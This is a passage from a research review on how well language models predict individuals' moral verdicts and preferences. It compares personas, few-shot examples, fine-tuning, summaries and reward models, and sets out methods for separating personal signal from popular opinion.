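The short persona raised accuracy by five to seven points. The larger GPT-5.4 didn't do detectably better with the whole transcript than the small model did with seven answers. The improvement disappeared when the researchers substituted traits that had failed the test in step 2, so shortening the transcript alone wasn't enough. The system had used other people's purchases to learn which answers to keep.

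It's unclear how much of the improvement came from knowing the individual. Everyone's prompt contained the same written rule, which could have improved predictions about shoppers in general, and the researchers didn't test the language model's purchase predictions without any personal information. A decision tree trained on the same two traits scored 68.5% with each person's own traits and 65.2% with traits shuffled between people, so about three points of the tree's score came from knowing the individual. The tree also beat the language model, though it had learned directly from the 400 purchase decisions.

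Deng and colleagues treat the participants' retest agreement of 85% as the ceiling. Under the earlier formula's assumptions, the ceiling would be about 92%, which leaves even more room for improvement. On a set of questions about cognitive biases, none of nine proposed traits produced a detectable gain, so how much a short persona helps evidently depends on the kind of decision.

### When the right answer comes from the text

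*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models, which score chatbot replies. Each of 2,830 questions came with a rubric, a short list of what the user asking it wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply that followed the rubric and one that avoided it, and the reward model had to choose between them.

The best model was up to 75.9% accurate without any information about the user. Adding up to ten items from the user's history lowered accuracy. The researchers then trained a separate model to read a user's history and write the likely rubric for a new question, using training questions where the rubric was known. Accuracy recovered with this inferred rubric and often exceeded the score without any history.

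Ma and colleagues attribute the damage from raw history to a mismatch with training, since standard reward models learn from questions and replies without any user history. The explanation for the kidney result is similar, but Sorensen and colleagues trained the decoder to use raw examples, while Ma and colleagues trained an encoder to turn them into a form the decoder could already use.

Training reward models with descriptions of users improved 12 of 15 scores with Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, but only 5 of 15 with the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The scores covered five methods across three subject areas.

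The benchmark favors written criteria because a rubric decides which reply counts as correct. Given the true rubric, Gemini chose correctly 98–99% of the time. Real users didn't choose between the replies, so this is mainly evidence that a model can follow explicit criteria. A test on Ines would have to use her actual verdicts, including any that conflict with her principles.

### Histories, summaries, retrieval and fine-tuning

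*VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared more methods on the same data, but all its users were invented. A language model wrote conversations for 3,504 personas with assigned personalities, jobs and interests. In one task, a model had to respond to an upsetting event with a coping strategy suited to the user's personality. In the other, it had to decide whether the user's leisure interests matched their type of job.

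| What the model had | Right coping strategy | Right answer about job and interests |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 21.5% | 50.0% |
| Full history | 18.4% | 60.8% |
| Summary of the history | 24.2% | 62.2% |
| Passages that shared words with the question | 21.5% | 55.5% |
| Passages similar in meaning | 22.7% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning on other personas | 18.0% | 84.0% |

Each figure is an average over six models. Summaries did better than full histories on both tasks, and better than retrieval, which adds only the passages that seem relevant to the question. The test set had only 128 personas, so differences of two or three points may be noise. The fine-tuned models were generally smaller than the prompted ones, which makes the comparison between them less exact.

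Retrieval did poorly because the useful evidence didn't resemble the question. A conversation about sport might reveal someone's personality, but a search for passages about an argument with a colleague wouldn't find that conversation. Choosing Ines's examples by similarity had the same problem with the surprise party.

Fine-tuning was by far the best method for jobs and interests and the worst for coping strategies. On the coping task, the fine-tuned models' replies were the closest to the reference replies but usually used the wrong strategy. The models had learned how a supportive reply sounds but not which strategy suited which personality. When Jiang and colleagues trained them on worked reasoning that spelled out the connection, accuracy rose by 44 percentage points on coping strategies and 8 on jobs and interests.

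The benchmark's designers used psychological research to decide which strategies suited which personalities, but real people with the same personality may prefer different strategies. A model could therefore learn the benchmark's rules perfectly and still predict individuals badly.

Even without fine-tuning, models don't always predict better from a short text than from the full personal data. Summaries did worse in studies by Park and colleagues and by Kinzinger and Hartmann, both of which used personal data closely related to the questions the model had to answer.

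### No test of all four methods on moral verdicts

No published study appears to have compared written principles, few-shot prompting, fine-tuning and personas on the same real people's moral verdicts. The value profiles study comes closest in method, but the "raters" in its moral data are values rather than people. Dickerson and colleagues used real people's moral choices but didn't test written principles or personas.

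*Learning Moral Diversity* predicts which moral values an individual annotator will find in a tweet, by adding a small set of trainable numbers for each annotator to BERT. On new tweets, two versions of this method did better than ordinary fine-tuning. But the experiment compared only forms of fine-tuning, and recognising that a tweet is about loyalty is different from judging whether someone acted wrongly.

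The everyday dilemmas that Deng, Wang and colleagues used to train individual models would suit the missing comparison well, because each participant judged both training and test dilemmas. A researcher could write principles based on each participant's training verdicts, separately put samples of those verdicts into prompts, and compare both methods with the individual models on the same test verdicts. Adding personas would require a description of each participant from another source, such as an interview or questionnaire.

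## How much of the accuracy comes from the person

If a model gets 77% of someone's verdicts right, part of that score comes from the cases, because some acts strike almost everyone as wrong. Another part may come from what the model has learned about people in general, and only the rest comes from what it knows about that person. Comparing four predictors on the same held-out verdicts helps separate these contributions.

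| Predictor | What it has to go on | What its improvement on the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | The most common label in the dataset | – |
| No-person baseline | The case | How well people's usual reaction to the case predicts the verdict |
| Another person's data | The case and someone else's verdicts or principles | The general benefit of such text, such as showing how people use the labels |
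| The person's own data | The case and this person's verdicts or principles | What the model has learned about this person |

The no-person baseline already gets Ines's cat case right, so her own data can't improve accuracy there. In the sweater case, a stranger's ten verdicts might show the model what kind of answer to give, but only Ines's own verdicts would show that she condemns kind lies.

### The person's share of the gain

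Sorensen and colleagues didn't test their decoder with another rater's examples, but their value profiles study supplies the other three scores. If $A$ is held-out accuracy, the person's share of the improvement over a constant guess is

$$\frac{A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{constant}}}$$

The table uses the largest set of examples tested on each dataset. We calculated the shares in the last three columns ourselves, and the study doesn't report them.

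| Dataset | Constant guess | No-person baseline | Most examples | Points gained from the case | Points gained from the person | Person's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 55.4% | 70.5% | 76.3% | 15.1 | 5.8 | 28% |
| OpinionQA | 39.7% | 52.0% | 62.3% | 12.3 | 10.3 | 46% |
| ValuePrism | 50.4% | 59.2% | 77.9% | 8.8 | 18.7 | 68% |
| DICES | 70.4% | 71.8% | 77.0% | 1.4 | 5.2 | 79% |

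The raters' own examples added almost the same number of points on hate speech and DICES, but their shares were 28% and 79%, respectively. The shares differ because the case itself is more useful for prediction on hate speech, where the wording of an online comment largely predicts whether someone will find it hateful. On DICES, about 70% of ratings have the same label, and reading the conversation added only 1.4 points to the score from always giving that label.

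The 79% is therefore a large share of a total gain of only 6.6 points. It is also imprecise, because the no-person score on DICES has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, which alone would allow a share from 65% to 93%.

OpinionQA was split by person, so all 77 questions also appeared in the training data. The no-person baseline could therefore learn the most popular answer to each question, which a constant guess can't do. In ValuePrism, the "raters" are written values. Two values can imply opposite judgments of the same act, so the act alone is a weak predictor of the judgment, and knowing the rater helps more.

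The shares also change under log loss, because it takes account of the model's confidence. The constant guess becomes a fixed set of probabilities that match how common each label is. The shares are then about 40% for hate speech, 34% for OpinionQA, 67% for ValuePrism and 59% for DICES, which reverses the order of hate speech and OpinionQA, and of ValuePrism and DICES.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest another ratio, which leaves out the constant guess:

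$$\frac{I(R \to Y \mid X)}{H(Y \mid X)}$$

This is the fraction by which information about the rater reduces the uncertainty that remains after the model has read the case. With the largest sets of examples, the reduction is 14–16% on the three datasets of real people and 36% on ValuePrism. By this measure, even the best personal data in the study left most of that uncertainty in place.

Some of that uncertainty is inconsistency, but some of it concerns stable opinions that the model failed to infer. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) looked for such opinions in a survey that asked people some questions twice. For person $i$ and question $j$, it subtracted the average answer to the question, $\bar{y}_j$:

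$$d_{ij} = y_{ij} - \bar{y}_j$$

The remainder is how far the person's answer differs from everyone else's on that question. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the predictable part of these differences. GPT-4.1-mini, which hadn't seen those earlier answers, recovered 10%, and fine-tuned models recovered less. So a small personal share can mean that the model had the wrong information about people or used it badly, rather than that people are much alike.

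### Strictness or principles?

A high personal share can come from one simple difference between raters. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted the DICES raters into two groups and gave each group a ready-made profile, the profiles kept 60% of the usable information in the examples. One profile begins "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior" and the other "Strong reaction to overt negativity or hate speech", so most of what the decoder learned about a DICES rater was apparently whether they were lenient or strict. Two groups kept 51% of the information on OpinionQA but none on hate speech or ValuePrism, where the raters evidently differed in more than one way.

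Ines condemned six of her ten cases. If most people would have condemned four, a model could predict her judgments better just by answering "wrong" more often, even if its predictions didn't reflect that she treats lies differently from silence. A researcher can test for this by adding a predictor that uses only the proportion of cases she condemned. In He, Qi and colleagues' study of chatbot preferences, a similarly simple predictor did about as well as the language models.

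### What the model knew and what it learned

A language model learns a lot about people's opinions from its original training, or pretraining. If researchers then fine-tune it on other people's verdicts, it also learns how this population judges this kind of case. The no-person baselines in the table had both kinds of training, so the 70.5% on hate speech doesn't measure how much the model knew before it saw any ratings.

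In Dickerson and colleagues' kidney experiments, fine-tuning on the pooled choices raised Gemma 3 27B's accuracy from 56.1% to 72.1%. Guessing would get 50%, so pretraining added roughly six points and other respondents' choices about 16, though part of the 16 may have come from learning how to do the task.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested decoders that hadn't trained on the dataset being predicted. Every decoder received a value profile, so differences between them can't come from extra information about the rater. The decoders trained on other raters from the same dataset predicted best and gave the most trustworthy probabilities. For each of the six datasets, the researchers also averaged the weights of decoders trained on the other five. The averaged decoder's loss was never higher than the raw language model's, so some of what fine-tuning teaches carries over to new populations and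 tasks. That may include how to use a profile and how confident to be. The decoders that hadn't trained on the dataset weren't tested without a profile, so these results can't show how much of the 70.5% comes from pretraining and how much from other people's ratings.

Examples can give a model that hasn't been fine-tuned information about the population as well as the person. In Jiang and colleagues' work on the World Values Survey, for example, GPT-4o improved when given a respondent's own statements, but another respondent's statements might have produced some of that improvement. Even with the improvement, GPT-4o was slightly less accurate than predicting the majority answer to each question.

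*PrivacySIM* (2026) found a similar shortfall in predictions of people's decisions about privacy. Given personal information, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 40.4% over five studies, while guessing the most common answer to each question scored 48.8%. The comparison somewhat favours the common answer, because the pool used to identify it included the people being predicted.

To separate the two kinds of knowledge from the person's contribution, researchers need to score an untrained and a trained model, each with and without the person's data. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), another version of Peng and colleagues' study, used this design to compare a model before and after it was fine-tuned to predict human behaviour.

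### How closely models follow popular opinion

Language models are good at estimating average moral judgments. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared four models' ratings of 144 short moral scenarios with the average ratings from 727 Americans. The correlations ranged from 0.93 to 0.97.

Individuals' answers were much harder to predict. Llama 3.3 70B used demographic descriptions of 16,000 people in 32 countries to predict their answers to 36 questions about family and gender roles. The predicted and actual answers correlated at 0.28. This figure may overstate how well the model predicted differences between people, because it pools all the questions and so also reflects differences between questions. The questions were also harder for the model, whose estimates of the average answers correlated with the real averages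 at only 0.52.

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, examined what happens when people disagree. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?" with 51,776 verdicts from commenters, and asked ten models to judge each dilemma repeatedly. For each dilemma, they measured

$$\Delta_i = \left|P_i^{\text{human}} - P_i^{\text{model}}\right|$$

where each $P$ is the share of verdicts that call the behaviour acceptable. Models came close to the human shares when more than 90% of commenters agreed. When commenters were almost evenly split, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for a panel that mixed answers from different models.

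A model that always gave the majority verdict would also show a gap that widens as people disagree more. If 95% of people call an act acceptable, its gap is 0.05, and if 55% do, its gap is 0.45. The real models were less extreme, but on the most divisive dilemmas they often settled on a single verdict. In an earlier version of the paper, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) report that this verdict was usually "acceptable". Since opinion on these dilemmas is almost evenly divided, this looks more like the models' own leaning than a tendency to follow the majority.

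Models also tended to side with the person telling the story in the original Reddit posts, even when over 90% of commenters condemned that person. When Russo and colleagues had a model retell the posts in neutral language, the tested models followed strong majorities about equally well whether those majorities condemned or supported the person.

Dillion and colleagues found that asking a model to describe the spread of human answers generally worked better than asking it the same question hundreds of times, though the best wording varied between models. Models may therefore contain more information about how people disagree than their repeated verdicts show. A researcher building a baseline without information about the person should ask the model what share of people would give each verdict, instead of asking for its own.

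A model can also get a low average error on individuals by keeping its predictions close to what is typical. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026), using 125 people's Facebook posts. GPT-4 and three small open models read each person's posts and filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. The researchers converted the answers to scores from 1 to 5 on five traits.

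On openness to experience, GPT-4 missed people's real scores by an average of 0.50 points, compared with 0.68 for random draws from a large reference population. That gap is weak evidence that GPT-4 used information about each person, because two of the small models missed by only 0.47 without being given any posts. Random draws are also easy to beat. If scores follow a bell curve, they miss by about 1.4 times as much as always guessing the average.

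GPT-4's error also grew as people's openness scores fell, from about 0.2 points for the highest-scoring quarter to 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the lowest quarter. A model that gave almost everyone a high score would produce the same pattern.

The posts helped in some cases. Llama's error on agreeableness fell from 1.33 to 0.68 with them, although an error of 1.33 is so large that a stranger's posts might have lowered it too. These results are for personality scores and older models, but predictions of moral verdicts could have the same weakness despite a good average.

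### How popular opinion enters each method

Where a person's verdicts leave gaps, an encoder can fill them with values that almost everyone holds. One profile that Gemma 2 9B wrote for a DICES rater lists respect for diverse viewpoints, kindness, empathy, an appreciation of humour and a dislike of hostile and inflammatory language. Most people would describe themselves this way, so the profile does little to show how this rater's judgments of toxicity differ from other people's. That may be one reason why this encoder's DICES profiles made predictions less accurate overall.

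Models also draw on a narrow range of values when they explain moral verdicts. In Russo and colleagues' data, the ten most common values accounted for 81.6% of the values models mentioned but 35.2% of those commenters mentioned. Autonomy, care and well-being alone made up 46% of the models' mentions and 12% of the commenters'. An encoder with the same narrow range might explain Ines's verdict about the neighbour and the divorce by writing that she respects autonomy. That explanation would be plausible but would miss her distinction between lying and keeping quiet.

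A decoder can reintroduce popular opinion when it interprets the text. "Honesty matters to her" is true of Ines, but most people would say the same of themselves and still excuse the sweater lie. A decoder that interprets the sentence as they would will predict "acceptable". "Lying is wrong even when it is kind" leaves much less room for that interpretation.

Models don't always make good use of precise information about a person. Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models each person's true scores on the five traits, so they no longer had to infer anything from posts, and asked them to answer the questionnaire accordingly. Only GPT-4 did this convincingly, and mainly for extraversion and neuroticism. The other models often stayed close to typical answers for people with unusual scores.

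In few-shot prompting, the model's predictions already partly reflect popular opinion, and ten examples may not be enough to change that. Fine-tuning on pooled verdicts trains the model to predict popular opinion.

A persona brings in beliefs about a group, which may be stereotypes. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes an analysis in which a few profile facts predicted digital twins' answers better than they predicted the real people's answers. Adding as many as 500 of each person's own earlier answers didn't improve accuracy, which was 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with the answers added.

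### Swapping in another person's data

To check whether Ines's principles tell the model anything about Ines, a researcher can replace them with another participant's and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. If $L$ is the average log loss, the total benefit of her text splits into two parts:

$$L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{own}} = (L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{other}}) + (L_{\text{other}} - L_{\text{own}})$$

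The left-hand brackets contain the benefit of having any participant's principles, and the right-hand brackets contain the benefit of having hers.

Someone else's principles can also make the model's predictions worse than having no principles. Suppose the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.3 in the sweater case with no principles, 0.7 with Ines's and 0.15 with a lenient stranger's. The losses are 1.74, 0.51 and 2.74 bits. The loss with Ines's principles is about 2.2 bits lower than with the stranger's, but only 1.2 bits lower than with none. The other 1 bit of the gap arises because the stranger's principles misled the model. Reporting all three scores, averaged over many strangers, helps readers avoid mistaking that effect for knowledge of Ines.

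What the swap tests depends on whose records replace the user's. Liu and colleagues compared several kinds of replacement, ranging from another user's records with similar content to a random user's entire profile. They excluded records for which they couldn't find enough close matches. They also checked whether the matching procedure could create an apparent personal effect where none existed.

Matching is easier if everyone in a moral study judges the same cases. Ines's verdicts on ten cases can then be replaced with another participant's, while the cases stay the same. Choosing a participant of the same age, occupation and politics would test whether the model has learned more about Ines than a demographic persona would contain.

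A population-level score can't replace this check. Russo and colleagues reduced their gap on divisive dilemmas from 31 to 5 percentage points by giving the model many value profiles, sampled by how often commenters mention each value on a given topic. None of the profiles described a particular commenter. Assigning them to commenters at random wouldn't change the score, because it measures how many people hold each view, not which people hold it.

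### Scoring the dissenting verdicts

Another check is to score only the cases where the person disagrees with the majority verdict. Predicting the majority verdict always fails on these cases, but a predictor that contradicted the majority every time would get them all right, so researchers also have to count how often it wrongly predicts disagreement.

With two possible verdicts, suppose a predictor departs from the majority verdict on some of $n$ cases, and is right on $c$ of those departures and wrong on $w$. Its accuracy compared with always predicting the majority verdict is

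$$A_{\text{predictor}} - A_{\text{majority}} = \frac{c - w}{n}$$

If Ines disagrees with the majority on 20 of 100 cases, always predicting the majority verdict is 80% accurate. A predictor that departs from the majority on 12 cases and is right on eight of them reaches 84%, though it has found only eight of her 20 dissents. If it is right on six of the 12, its accuracy stays at 80%, even though it has identified her dissents better than chance.

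The majority should come from the other participants, because counting Ines's own vote would make her look more conventional than she is. If five people judge a case and she is on the winning side of a 3–2 vote, removing her vote leaves a tie.

Dissenting verdicts are also noisier than verdicts that agree with the majority. Suppose that Ines's settled view differs from the majority on 10 of 100 cases, and that she contradicts her settled view 10% of the time. On average, she will give nine real dissents and nine accidental ones. A predictor that knew all her settled views would get only half of these 18 verdicts right. A low score on dissenting verdicts is therefore hard to interpret without a retest, or at least a comparison with the score from another participant's principles.

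For ratings on a scale, researchers can report errors separately for people with low, middle and high scores, as Di Cursi and colleagues did. They should split the no-person baseline's errors the same way, because its default answer may happen to be close to the scores of people at one end of the scale.

### Deleting or reversing a principle

With a text bottleneck, a researcher can also change one principle and see which predictions move. If the decoder is working properly, changes to Ines's text should have these effects:

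| Principle text | Cat case | Sweater case |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Wrong | Wrong |
| Principle about lying deleted | Wrong | Acceptable |
| Principle about lying reversed | Wrong | Acceptable |
| Principle about promises deleted | Wrong | Wrong |
| Principle about promises reversed | Acceptable | Wrong |

Deleting the principle about promises changes neither prediction, because the decoder falls back on popular opinion and most people condemn neglecting the cat anyway. Deletion only tests whether a principle adds anything to what the model would predict without it, so the decoder may still have used this one. Reversing the principle tests that, because the reversal would make no difference if the decoder didn't use it.

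The probabilities are worth checking as well as the verdicts. In the sweater case, reversing the principle about lying should make "acceptable" more likely than deleting it does. If an unrelated prediction, such as one about a concert ticket, also changes, the general tone of the text may be affecting the decoder's output.

Passing these tests doesn't show that the principles are true of Ines. A decoder could follow "Lying to people outside the family is wrong" and change its predictions correctly when that principle is deleted or reversed, but still predict the wrong verdict about her grandmother. Showing that the principle fits her requires her held-out verdicts.

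### When popular opinion is good evidence

Some of what the model knows about other people helps it predict Ines's judgments. If 90% of people condemn neglecting the cat, 90% is a sensible first estimate of the probability that Ines will too, and a predictor that ignored it would usually do worse. In the earlier calculation for the sweater case, this knowledge kept the probability of "wrong" at 82.5% after Ines had condemned two white lies. Those two verdicts alone would have suggested 100%, which is far too high.

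In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025), demographics and a person's earlier statements of belief both tended to improve predictions, and using them together worked best for most kinds of belief. The exception was sports and entertainment, where demographics added little but earlier statements still helped.

This defence works if the goal is accurate prediction and the model's predictions are based on the right population. The views of Reddit commenters may be a poor guide to those of a pharmacist who has never used the site. The model's estimate of that population's views also has to be accurate. If it answers "acceptable" whenever a case is difficult, those answers aren't evidence of what anyone thinks. Finally, Ines's own verdicts must be able to change the prediction when they conflict with the population's views.

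Accuracy that comes from popular opinion doesn't show that a principle text describes Ines, since a generic text might predict most of her verdicts equally well. It is also a poor basis for using predictions in place of people's votes. Suppose 60 of 100 people would call an act wrong, and the predictor has that figure but no information about the individuals. Predicting the more likely verdict for each person is right 60% of the time and turns a 60–40 vote into a unanimous one. Adding up each person's 60% probability instead would restore the 60–40 result, but the predictions still wouldn't show which side Ines was on.
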